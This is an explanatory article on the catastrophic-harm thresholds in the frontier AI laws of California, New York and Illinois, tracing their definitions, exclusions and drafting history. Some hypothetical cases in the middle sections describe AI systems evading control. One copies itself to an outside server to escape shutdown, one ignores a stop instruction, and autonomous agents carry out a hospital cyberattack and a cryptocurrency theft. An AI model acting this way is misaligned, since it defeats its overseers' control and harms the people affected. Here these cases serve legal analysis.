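# Catastrophe-only harm thresholds in frontier AI laws and the case for and against them

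## The laws that regulate only catastrophic AI risk, and what they require

California, New York and Illinois each have a law regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three concern the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Supporters and critics disagree about whether an AI law should be limited to disasters this large.

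Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

An AI model learns from data through training, in which computers adjust a very large number of numerical settings called weights. The three statutes define a "foundation model" as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT fit that description. Under these laws, a foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

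That number is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each operation is a basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the figure is the total for all of training, though people often mistake it for a speed. A high-end AI chip performs about a quadrillion operations per second at its peak. At that rate, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the total, and ten thousand chips would need a little under four months.

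Under SB 53, as reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the computing power counted includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for narrower purposes), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes. New York and Illinois have the same rule. A business that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model a little probably does not become a frontier developer by doing so, because SB 53's definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use".

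The 10^26 figure goes back to an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above that threshold in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so the real number was probably larger, and it will have grown since.

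A second test is based on revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a high-revenue parent company cannot avoid the large-developer duties by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have far fewer duties.

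Both tests apply to whoever built the model. A hospital, bank or employer that uses an AI system on people is usually called a deployer in AI policy, and the three laws place no duties on deployers. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that under New York's law, companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on top of them, are not frontier developers. The statutes also use the verb "deploy", but there it means a developer making its own model available to others.

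One practical reason to regulate developers is that the dangers California's legislature named in SB 53's findings (AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control) depend mostly on what a model can do, and developers can test for that before anyone outside the company has access. Another is that some of the risk arises before there are any deployers, while a company is using a new model only internally, and the laws cover that period too. The legislature added that it wanted to follow the frontier of research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

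### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The first of these bills was California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost. It covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million worth of computing, plus some cheaper fine-tuned versions. It also went further than anything that has become law since. According to CSIS, it imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters and on auditors, as well as on developers, and its "kill switch" provision required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has a kill switch provision.

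After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to report on frontier AI policy. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, and Wiener's second attempt at a bill, SB 53, cited it in its opening findings. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the act on 19 December 2025. Lawmakers then had to pass the changes as a separate bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

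The amendment to New York's RAISE Act, according to the text from the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, much of which matches SB 53 almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the other changes. California's revenue test replaced the old definition of a large developer, which was based on computing. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%: a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, where the original act allowed $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million, where it allowed $30 million. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, still presented the result as an advance on California's law, citing a dedicated state office, faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*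 (2025).

The third law is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, but its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common template. "Patchwork" is a fair description of the deadlines and paperwork, but all three statutes use the same definition of which risks count, including its exceptions.

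Two other states have considered similar bills. On 24 July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate approved frontier AI rules as part of a $575 million economic development package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described them as an attempt at the strictest state safeguards in the country. But the House version of the package contains no such rules. The two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the bill dies if they have not agreed by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026).

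Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in June 2025, has advanced less. *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025), an entry on the legislative tracker MichiganVotes, shows that the bill moved between House committees but had not received a floor vote by March 2026. CSIS, whose analysis covers events through June 2026, judged that it was not close to final approval.

### What developers must do

The most demanding duty in the three enacted laws requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company handles ten listed matters, including the level of capability at which it considers a model dangerous, the protections it applies at that level, its use of outside assessors, and its security against theft of the model's weights. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change,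 it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

All three laws let the company choose its own danger levels and safeguards rather than setting a safety standard, and the state can fine the company for breaking its commitments. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before releasing any new model, it will have outside experts test the model's usefulness in making biological weapons. If the developer skips the test, it has violated the law. A rival that never made the promise can skip the same test, as long as it explains its approach to outside testing in its framework. The first developer can also drop its promise later if it publishes the change with a justification. New York's wording is slightly firmer than California's, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, but the structure is the same.

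When a frontier developer of any size releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers that already include this information in a system card, the technical document often published with a new model, do not need a separate report. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

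Developers give other information to state officials in confidence. Large developers must send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, a defined list of events that includes losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. A separate rule forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

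Only Illinois requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year, with no financial interest on either side, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, and how good its internal controls are. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model, so Morrison Foerster overstates slightly in calling these safety audits of frontier models. The Massachusetts proposal would add a testing requirement.

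| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same; exemption for university research | Same as California |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
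| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

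In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and only large frontier developers can owe them. A frontier developer below the revenue line therefore has duties but faces no fine under these provisions for ignoring them. For a company just above the line, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the biggest developers it is a far smaller share, and the money alone seems unlikely to change their plans.

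### The harm threshold

The compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies must comply. A company can check both against its own records, usually well before it releases anything. The harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage that a risk must involve before the duties apply to it, so applying this threshold requires forecasting what a model might do.

Almost every duty in these statutes depends on the harm threshold. The statutes define a frontier AI framework as protocols for managing "catastrophic risks", a term that covers only risks that meet the threshold. The same definition applies to the risk summaries in the transparency reports, the confidential summaries to the state and the rule against misleading statements about risk. The other duties are fairly minor: disclosing basic facts about each model, filing registrations in New York and Illinois, and reporting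 a few kinds of incident for which a single injury is enough. A developer could publish a framework that doesn't mention discrimination, fraud or the safety of children and still comply.

Two hypothetical companies show that a developer can meet one of the laws' thresholds without meeting the other. The first has a frontier model and $600 million in revenue, so the laws cover it in full. If employers use its model to screen job applicants and the model marks down older people, these laws still don't require the company to look for the problem, because lost job offers are not deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of property damage. The second is a start-up whose model took only 10^24 operations to train but is very good at designing pathogens. That risk could easily meet the harm threshold, but the start-up has no duties under these laws because it is not a frontier developer.

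California's legislature expected the coverage thresholds to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their state's law, including that definition, in annual reports that begin in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

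## How the laws define catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in a single long sentence, and a risk has to meet every condition in it. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, so a close reading of California's text holds for all three states. Rearranged as a formula, the text that AGORA reproduces looks like this:

```
a foreseeable and material risk
AND the developer's work with a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm
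AND ( more than 50 people dead or seriously injured
      OR more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost )
AND the harm comes from a single incident
AND in that incident the model
    ( gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
      OR carries out a cyberattack or listed crime with no meaningful human oversight
      OR evades the control of its developer or user )
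AND no exclusion applies
```

### The conditions one by one

The definition covers risks, so it applies before anyone has come to harm. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the statute neither defines these words nor attaches a probability to them. In ordinary legal use, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable developer could anticipate, and a material risk is large enough to matter to a decision. If a developer puts the chance that its model will help someone start an epidemic at 1 in 10,000, it is unclear from the text whether that risk is material, though with thousands of lives at stake a court might well think so. While the bill was pending, the trade group Chamber of Progress complained about this vagueness and asked for clear and objective thresholds, but lawmakers never added them to this part of the definition. The group's letter appears in the July 2025 edition of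 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that committee staff wrote for lawmakers before a hearing.

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also materially contribute to the harm. "Storage" matters because thieves could copy a dangerous model from a badly secured server, and "use" covers models that a company runs only internally. Material contribution is a looser test than causation. A terrorist who releases a nerve agent is the main cause of the deaths, but a developer whose model solved a hard step in making it may still have contributed materially. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California’s SB 53* contrasts this test with the narrower standard in the RAISE Act before its amendment, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

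The casualty threshold is "more than 50" deaths and serious injuries combined, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The statute does not define "serious injury", so courts would have to decide whether a broken arm or a severe psychiatric crisis qualifies. Elsewhere it uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", also without defining them.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it should include stolen cryptocurrency, trade secrets and perhaps destroyed data, as well as buildings. The text covers loss as well as damage, so a theft counts even if the stolen thing is unharmed. It is less clear whether a business's lost income counts. If an attack ruins equipment and closes a chain of hospitals for a month, the equipment clearly counts as damaged property, but a developer could argue that the lost revenue does not.

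The harm must arise "from a single incident", and the statute doesn't define "incident" either. The phrase comes at the end of the clause about property, so a determined lawyer could argue that it applies only to the billion-dollar threshold, not the 50-person one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied it to both. The September 2025 edition of its *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the two amounts and then explains that "such harm" must arise from a single incident. On that reading, many small harms from the same model may never add up to a catastrophic risk.

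The last condition concerns what the model does in the incident. There are three pathways, each with its own limits.

The weapons pathway covers expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It applies even if a human is fully in charge and the model only advises. The term "expert-level" is undefined, but the Assembly committee illustrated it with the difference between a search engine, which might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, and a frontier model, which can pull that information together and guide the user through making a new one. Conventional explosives are not on the list, so helping someone build a truck bomb does not fall under this pathway, however many people the bomb kills.

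The autonomy pathway covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The autonomy requirement applies to cyberattacks too, so if a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside this pathway even if it does $5 billion of damage.

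The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 was much broader on this point. According to the Assembly committee, its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no mention of autonomy. For other crimes, the model had to act with only "limited human intervention", and the list covered any serious or violent felony. Under California law, those felonies include arson and kidnapping, neither of which is in the final law. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had objected that existing software could already assist in a cyberattack.

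Murder and theft require intent, and it is not obvious how to apply them to software. SB 1047 dealt with this by supposing a human "with the requisite mental state" in the model's place, but SB 53 has no such phrase. If a hospital group let a frontier model set drug doses and an error killed 60 patients one night, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk very likely would not cover the deaths. The autonomy pathway probably would not apply, because a nurse who made the same honest mistake would not be a murderer. The case also involves no weapon and no loss of control over the model.

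The control pathway requires a model to evade the control of its developer or user, whether or not it commits a crime. A model that copies itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown would seem to qualify. A model that continues a task after its user tells it to stop is a harder case, because the statute does not specify how much disobedience counts as evasion.

SB 53 repeats the full definition in its whistleblower chapter. The wording is nearly identical, but it refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. The chapter therefore protects an employee of a frontier developer who raises a concern about one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published framework need not cover that model. The term "catastrophic risk" also limits which local laws SB 53 displaces. Cities and counties may not add their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic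 risk, but this restriction doesn't affect their rules on, for example, biased hiring software.

### What the definition excludes

Even if a risk meets every condition, it drops out if one of four exclusions applies.

Three of the exclusions are in the definition itself. One excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A chatbot that recites a page from a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk, but one that combines fragments from forty papers into a working recipe might, because the recipe did not exist in that form before. The scope of this exclusion will depend largely on how courts read "substantially similar".

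This exclusion has a longer history than the others. An early version of SB 1047 counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to" a covered model. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) pointed out that the bill might not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could have used a knife instead. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, which the bill's author and sponsors had wanted to protect. Staff admitted that the new wording also had a gap, because the information online might have come from another advanced AI. SB 53 closes that gap in its text with the phrase "a source other than a foundation model", but in practice it may be hard to prove who or what first wrote an anonymous web page.

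Another exclusion covers lawful federal government activity, such as a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer.

The definition also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For example, if a bank runs a frontier model as a customer-service assistant on the same system as a faulty trading program, and the trading program loses $2 billion, the model's presence does not make the loss a catastrophic risk. This exclusion mostly repeats the material contribution test, but it gives developers a clear sentence to cite.

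A fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage or loss. This exclusion is in a different section of the statute from the definition. If an autonomous attack does $200 million of damage to a listed company and its shares then lose $3 billion in value, only the $200 million counts toward the threshold.

Business groups seem to have influenced the definition considerably. In July 2025 the Chamber of Commerce coalition proposed a list of exclusions, which the Assembly committee printed. The list included publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", which presumably meant federal operations. All three are now excluded. The coalition also wanted to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but the legislature mostly rejected this and kept extortion, theft by false pretense and autonomous cyberattacks in the definition. By September,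 committee staff were listing the new exemptions among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". The public-information exclusion predates the coalition's proposal, though, as it was already in SB 1047 a year earlier.

### Two common misreadings

The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though people often describe it as 50 deaths. The opening summary of the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis makes this error, defining catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although the full definition appears a page later. Attacks and industrial accidents often injure many more people than they kill, so a deaths-only threshold would miss events that this one covers.

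The other mistake makes the law look much broader than it is. The Future of Privacy Forum presents the definition as a list of four things a frontier model could do: contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, help with a weapon, commit an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, "or" evade control. Taken literally, the list makes any one of the four enough. A model that gave expert help with a chemical weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could hurt only three people, and so would a model that evaded its user's control and did nothing else.

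The statute joins these items differently. One of the two amounts of harm is always necessary, and so is one of the three pathways. The three-victim weapon fails on the amount. The hospital error that kills 60 patients passes easily on the amount and probably fails on the pathways. (The list is also off by one person and one dollar, since the statute requires "more than" each figure.)

### Where the numbers came from

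The figures changed several times in two years.

| Version | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Mass casualties, for weapons only | $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes only |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties | $500 million, except for weapons |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
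| SB 53, committee amendments, 16 July 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) and Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

SB 1047 began with different thresholds for different dangers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 text, under which harm from a weapon counted only if it caused "mass casualties", a term the text did not quantify. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a crime by an autonomous model, counted only if it did at least $500 million of damage. So a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people by shutting down hospitals would not have qualified because of the deaths alone.

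The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but disliked the dollar threshold. In comments that the Senate committee quoted, it called $500 million "remarkably high" and warned that developers would struggle to assess it in preliminary testing. The second point also applies to SB 53. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a simulated power company, but it can't determine from a test whether a real break-in would cost $400 million or $4 billion. The institute recommended removing the threshold for cyberattacks and crimes, and counting property damage from weapons.

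By June 2024 the bill's term was "critical harm", and cyberattacks and autonomous crimes could now qualify by causing either mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Unlike SB 53, the Assembly committee's text let damage from cyberattacks add up "over multiple related incidents" and included a final clause for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". That clause could have covered disasters the bill didn't list. SB 53 covers only its three listed pathways, so its definition excludes a billion-dollar disaster that a frontier model causes in some other way.

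SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in a few ways, though. It counts property damage from weapons, as the institute had wanted, and covers autonomous cyberattacks on any target, whereas SB 1047 required an attack on critical infrastructure.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also used the term "critical harm", but set numerical thresholds of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The July draft of California's SB 53 used the same thresholds. Later that month, California lowered the number of people dead or injured to 50.

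Neither SB 53's findings nor the committee analyses of the two California bills explain either number. In July 2025 the Assembly committee went through the main amendments in detail and gave reasons for new rules on reporting, audits, revenue and penalties, but it did not discuss the cut from 100 people to 50. That change appears in the marked-up bill, under a paragraph about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". Halving the number of victims makes the law cover more risks, so it is more than a clarification. Staff did give a reason for the choice of pathways, which is that frontier models can do things that earlier technology could not, but that has no bearing on whether the number should be 50, 10 or 500.

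The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" was also removed quietly. The draft of 8 July counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", wording that the Chamber of Commerce coalition called contradictory and said vastly expanded the bill. The enacted version counts only harm from a single incident. The committee's September list of significant changes mentioned "narrowing and refining various definitions" but did not name this change, which may matter more in practice than the change from 100 people to 50.

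New York and Illinois then adopted the same figures. Both laws follow California's template, so the numbers probably spread by copying, and the match among the three states is weak evidence that the figures are right. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and lawmakers often choose round numbers. But this cut-off decides almost everything a developer must do under these laws, so lawmakers should have given at least a paragraph of argument for it.

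Inflation will also lower SB 53's $1 billion threshold in real terms. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation every year from 2026, but SB 53 has no such rule. If prices rise 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy only what about $744 million buys now, so the law will gradually cover smaller losses without legislators having decided to lower the threshold.

California's yearly review of definitions covers only whom to regulate. The Department of Technology must consider, for example, whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can check this. The department has no duty to consider whether 50 people or $1 billion is still a sensible threshold, or whether the three pathways still match what models can do.

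Earlier drafts had the same limit. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change the law's scope by regulation, but only by redefining "large developer". Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only advise, so even a change to the coverage rules needs a new bill. California's legislature can change the harm threshold at any time.

### Three worked cases

A man with little scientific training uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a train station. Nobody dies, but 60 people suffer serious injuries.

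This attack counts because the definition covers serious injuries as well as deaths. Nobody died, so it would not count under a deaths-only threshold. It falls under the weapons pathway because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon, even though a human planned and carried out the attack. If 15 of the victims had only mild symptoms and went home the same evening, the count would fall to 45 and the attack would no longer qualify. It would also not qualify if the model had only repeated instructions from a published manual. Under the RAISE Act as first passed, 60 injuries would have been too few.

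An unsupervised AI agent breaks into the systems of a regional hospital network. Equipment fails, seriously injuring 40 patients, and property damage totals $900 million.

This is an autonomous cyberattack and a single incident, so it meets those conditions, but it falls short of both thresholds. It harmed 40 people, not the required 51, and caused $900 million in damage, not $1 billion. The law does not combine the two measures, so an event can come close to both thresholds and still not qualify. If the company that owns the hospitals also lost $300 million in market value, that loss would not count because the law excludes lost equity value. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would probably have covered this attack, since $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was enough.

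A developer assessing this model before release would not know that the damage would stop at 40 people and $900 million. It would see a model able to attack hospitals by itself, and if an attack of this size is foreseeable, a slightly worse one probably is too. The developer should therefore treat the capability as a catastrophic risk, even though this attack did not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The exact amount of harm matters more after the attack, when the company has to work out whether it must report it.

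On Friday evening, a user tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can, then goes away. By Monday morning, the agent has stolen $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency.

The amount is large enough, and cryptocurrency is intangible property. A human who did this would be guilty of theft. The user set the goal, but a single instruction on Friday hardly seems like meaningful supervision of what followed. The theft must also be a single incident, which it almost certainly was if the agent emptied one exchange through one flaw in its software.

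Now suppose that the agent took $40 from each of 30 million people. The total is the same, but a developer could argue that these were 30 million small thefts rather than one incident. In support, it could point out that the July draft covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" and that the legislature removed those words. The state would probably still win, because SB 53 also directs courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and one agent's continuous operation over a weekend is an incident in the everyday sense of the word. The state would have a much harder time if the agent had taken the same money over six months, by different methods, from unconnected victims.

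## Why the drafters kept the definition narrow

Senator Scott Wiener got the idea for a law about AI catastrophes from people who build AI. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview, he recalled that lab employees and start-up founders in San Francisco had invited him to a series of dinners. They told him they were worried about safety and that the labs had made only non-binding pledges. SB 1047 grew out of those conversations. New York Senator Andrew Gounardes said in a State Senate press release that he introduced the RAISE Act because experts had warned that unchecked AI could carry out devastating cyberattacks, produce bioweapons or commit severe financial crimes.

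That explains why both senators wrote bills about disasters, but not why they left out other harms or why a disaster has to hurt more than 50 people in a single incident. The sponsors and their allies have given several reasons for leaving out other harms, but very few for the 50-person, single-incident threshold.

### Other bills for other harms

In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Zeff (2025) asked Wiener why SB 53 concentrated on the worst harms. Wiener replied that AI also brings algorithmic discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams, but that other bills in California and elsewhere dealt with those. He said SB 53 "was never intended to cover the field". He had made the same point in July 2025, when he told lawmakers at a committee hearing that bills on deepfakes and discrimination had gone through that committee (hearing transcript, CalMatters,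 *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Gounardes, thinks a single comprehensive AI law would make about as much sense as a single law for the whole economy. He argued in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that AI touches too many subjects and changes too fast for one law to cover, and that lawmakers who bundled everything into one controversial bill might miss their chance to act on many of the issues. He said in TechSpective's *Prudent guardrails for the AI race* (2025) that the RAISE Act was not about bias or discrimination because "there are separate bills working on that".

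Bores had sponsored some of those separate bills himself. By March 2025 he had introduced more than half a dozen AI bills, including the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, City & State (2025) reported. His congressional campaign platform covered children's safety, privacy, deepfakes and the effects of AI on work as well as frontier model safety, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). It would therefore be unfair to read his focus on catastrophe in one bill as indifference to AI's other harms.

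But a division of labor only works if the other bills pass. The consumer protection bill was still in committee when City & State interviewed Bores. In California, Pluribus News reported that Wiener's bill won final passage in the same session that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions failed at the last stage without a vote. It was her second attempt in two years. Whether existing laws protect people from these harms is a separate and more complicated question.

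Wiener's argument supports limiting the law to certain kinds of harm, but it gives no reason to exclude smaller cases of the same kind. It is a good reason to leave hiring discrimination out of a frontier AI law, because another law can deal with hiring. But if a frontier model could help someone injure 30 people with a nerve agent, that risk would fall below the harm threshold, and a bill on deepfakes or biased hiring software wouldn't deal with it either.

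### What frontier models add to existing risks

The experts whom Governor Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto offered a test for choosing which risks to regulate. Lawmakers should concentrate on marginal risk, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. That is the risk a new model adds to what society already puts up with from older technology such as search engines:

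```
marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with the tools people already have
```

Suppose a would-be poisoner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a working nerve agent with textbooks and a search engine, and a 1 in 50 chance with a frontier model. The model raises the chance of success by 1.9 percentage points, making it 20 times as high. If the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 with the model, the model has added nothing, even if its answers look alarming. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information follows the same logic.

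Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this test to justify SB 53's three pathways (weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control). They wrote that each of these capabilities required expert knowledge before frontier models. A large cyberattack, for example, used to require a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malicious code and find a target's weak points by itself.

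This is a reasonable way to choose pathways, but staff applied it loosely. They had used a nearly identical paragraph in the committee's July 2025 analysis, when the list still included merely assisting in a cyberattack. The paragraph's reasoning fits the July list better, because if the worry is that hacking no longer takes expertise, a model that coaches a beginner through an attack should count too.

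The test also doesn't clearly rule out the harms critics want to add. The same committee analysis discusses deepfakes meant to influence elections, and research finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than people. Those look like marginal risks too, since a forger with older tools would have needed far more time and skill. Bias in hiring software is a weaker candidate, because employers used automated screening long before frontier models existed. Bommasani and colleagues did not claim to have settled these questions. They wrote that they focused on frontier models because that was how they understood Newsom's request. They also wrote that they had not covered every way people can misuse AI and were not arguing for or against any particular law.

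The test can't explain the numbers either. A model that makes a nerve agent 20 times easier to produce helps the poisoner just as much whether the poison injures 15 people or 60. The July analysis came closest to discussing the size of the threshold when it observed that a high one would capture "only the most dire situations", but it gave no reason to want a high threshold.

### Harms that no one can put right afterwards

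Most law punishes people or makes them pay damages after they have done harm. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, which sponsored SB 1047, argued at a 2024 town hall that this is not good enough for mass-casualty attacks. According to *Wiener*, Transformer's report on the event, people asked why the bill didn't simply regulate how people use AI. Kagan replied that using a model to kill thousands was already illegal, which wouldn't stop a terrorist group, and that for some risks it makes no sense to wait and "try to send someone to jail after it happens".

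Lawyers and economists call rules that apply before any harm *ex ante* and those that apply afterwards *ex post*. Part of the case for *ex ante* rules is about incentives. Suppose a developer is worth $2 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm to society is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the danger would save society far more than it cost, but the shareholders would lose money on it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore won't make the company buy the safeguard, but a rule that applies before release might.

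Bores made a more everyday version of the argument in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Companies used to compete by skimping on cybersecurity, so New York required any business holding consumer data to take reasonable security measures and to report breaches. He wanted the RAISE Act to set a similar minimum for AI. The comparison supports having rules in advance, but New York's data security rules are not limited to billion-dollar breaches.

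Wiener also gave a political reason to prevent disasters. Assemblymember Diane Dixon feared that the bill would stifle innovation. According to CalMatters' transcript of the September 2025 hearing, Wiener told her that doing nothing was the bigger danger to innovation because, if something went badly wrong, the public would react strongly and much harsher rules could follow.

Prevention is the best argument for a high threshold, because fines and compensation work worst on the largest disasters, but it doesn't justify these particular figures. Most of the companies the law covers could afford to pay for $1 billion in damage. The San Francisco Public Press put the combined value of the five Bay Area companies under SB 53 at nearly $5.7 trillion in September 2025. If the worry is harm too large for a developer to pay for, the dollar threshold could be much higher. One death is enough to count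 as harm that money can't undo, yet a single suicide falls far short of the bill's definitions. Wiener partly conceded this at the September hearing, when he said that models had encouraged children to kill themselves, which was "catastrophic for that family" but "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

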